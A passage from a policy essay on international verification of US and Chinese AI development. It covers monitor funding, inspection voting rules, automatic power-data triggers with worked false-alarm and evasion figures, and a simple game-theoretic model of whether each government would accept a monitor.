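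Georgia is a similar case with monitors on the ground. After the 2008 war between the two countries, Russia closed the OSCE mission there and vetoed the renewal of the UN's. The European Union sent about 200 unarmed monitors, who still patrol, but Russia and the local authorities have never let them into the two breakaway regions where Russian troops are based.

A coalition of willing states could start an AI monitor on these terms now. It could track chip sales, buy satellite images and interview whistleblowers, but it could not count the chips inside an American or Chinese building. If all its members were American allies, the Chinese government would treat its reports on China as Western intelligence.

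### Money that no single state can stop

If an AI monitor cost $100 million a year and used the UN's regular budget shares, the United States and China would pay $42 million between them. If both stopped paying, a reserve of $50 million would cover the shortfall for about 14 months. Equal shares, as in Sinai, would leave the monitor even more exposed to nonpayment.

The parties could instead pay in advance. A fund of $2.5 billion that paid out 4% a year would cover the whole budget, and the two powers' share would be a single payment of $1.05 billion. That sum is small beside what their companies spend on data centres, and no later government could cancel the payment in a quarrel, though governments are usually reluctant to give up annual control of spending. The fund would need to hold several currencies in several countries, because the United States could easily obstruct a monitor that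 kept all its money in dollars, as its 2025 sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court show.

### Inspections that no state has to request

Voting rules decide how easily a powerful state can protect itself or a friend:

| Arrangement | What has to happen | Can one state block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council mandate | 9 of 15 votes and no veto | Yes, any permanent member |
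| OSCE mission | Agreement of all 57 members | Yes, any member |
| Challenge inspection in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Agreement of the US and China | Yes, either |
| Inspection under the 1996 nuclear test ban | 30 of 51 council members vote for it | No |
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | It proceeds unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it | No |
| Automatic trigger | The data cross an agreed threshold | No |

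The mechanisms in the last two rows of the table do not need anyone's approval, but only the automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose also works without anyone making an accusation.

An automatic rule has let the UN restore sanctions over the objections of two veto holders. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, if a party reported a serious Iranian breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany reported one in August 2025. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, because a veto would only have blocked the resolution needed to prevent it. The sanctions came back in September, though both countries refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could similarly have inspections and penalties continue unless the parties vote to stop them.

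The network that monitors for nuclear tests is the best evidence that a monitoring body can keep receiving data without anyone having to accuse a state of a violation. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the test ban treaty, yet both host stations, and the network detected all six of North Korea's tests. Inspectors cannot follow up on these detections because the treaty has never entered into force. A powerful host state can also switch off its stations. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity temporarily stopped transmitting, and a Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary.

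Suppose the monitor compares declared power use with the grid's records every week at each of the 48 data centres of States A and B in the earlier example. If the comparison has a typical error of 2 megawatts (one standard deviation of a normal distribution) and the parties set the trigger for an inspection at an unexplained excess of 4 megawatts, honest sites will set off about 57 inspections a year. Raising the trigger to 6 megawatts cuts these false alarms to about three a year.

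Under the higher trigger, a cheat could hide 6 megawatts of power use, enough to run about 4,300 H100 chips with their servers and cooling. At the rate used before, those chips would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in a week, but would take more than two months to reach 10^25. Averaging the readings over several months would reveal a smaller steady excess, but too late to enforce the lower limit. Power data could therefore trigger inspections if the limit were fairly high, but enforcing a strict limit would require the network taps as well.

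Some of the data used in the inspection formula should also come from sources the host does not control, such as chip makers' sales figures and commercial satellite images of cooling equipment. The host could still turn inspectors away, but it would be refusing an inspection required under a formula it had agreed to, and it could not claim that a rival's accusation had prompted the inspection.

### Whether the United States and China want a monitor

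Whether a monitor suits a government depends on how that government ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose that restraint by both sides is worth 3 to it, an open race is worth 1, and racing in secret while the other side holds back is worth 4. If the monitor catches secret work with probability d, and the other side then resumes its own work, cheating is worth on average:

4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

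This falls below 3 once d exceeds one third, so even a mediocre monitor would make restraint the better choice. If the government values a secret win at 10, the monitor has to catch at least 78% of violations. If it prefers an open race to restraint by both sides, no monitor will persuade it to hold back.

Trump's refusal to "stifle growth" suggests that he prefers the race. So does Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument on 20 November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Four days earlier, the US government had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China is unlikely to let American inspectors count its chips while the United States is trying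 to reduce their number.

The two governments do share some narrower interests. Bessent said in the same interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in decisions on major military action. Former US officials argue that the two countries' AI talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the planned alert channel doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, only to accept that both are vulnerable.

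None of this yet involves verification. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is also among the hardest to verify, since the evidence is inside military command systems. Crisis channels between the two governments have also failed before. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

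How the governments have organised the talks is another obstacle. China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place inside the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), so a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Asia Society finds that neither government has an agency with both the expertise to test models and the authority to act on the results. The main American testing centre relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations. An inspectorate would need a counterpart in each government that could arrange access and answer for a company's conduct.

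Preventing AI-assisted biological weapons may be the most promising place to start, since both governments would lose if a terrorist group acquired them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council in September that all countries could agree to prohibit this use of AI, and separately proposed systems for verifying states' commitments (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. So his objection to global control of AI does not extend to every form of international verification.

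Such an agreement would require testing models more than counting chips, and it would not restrict the race for larger models. It might still give each government some experience of admitting the other's experts or a neutral team. Egypt and Israel accepted their monitors only after four wars in 25 years. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs are already on the agenda.
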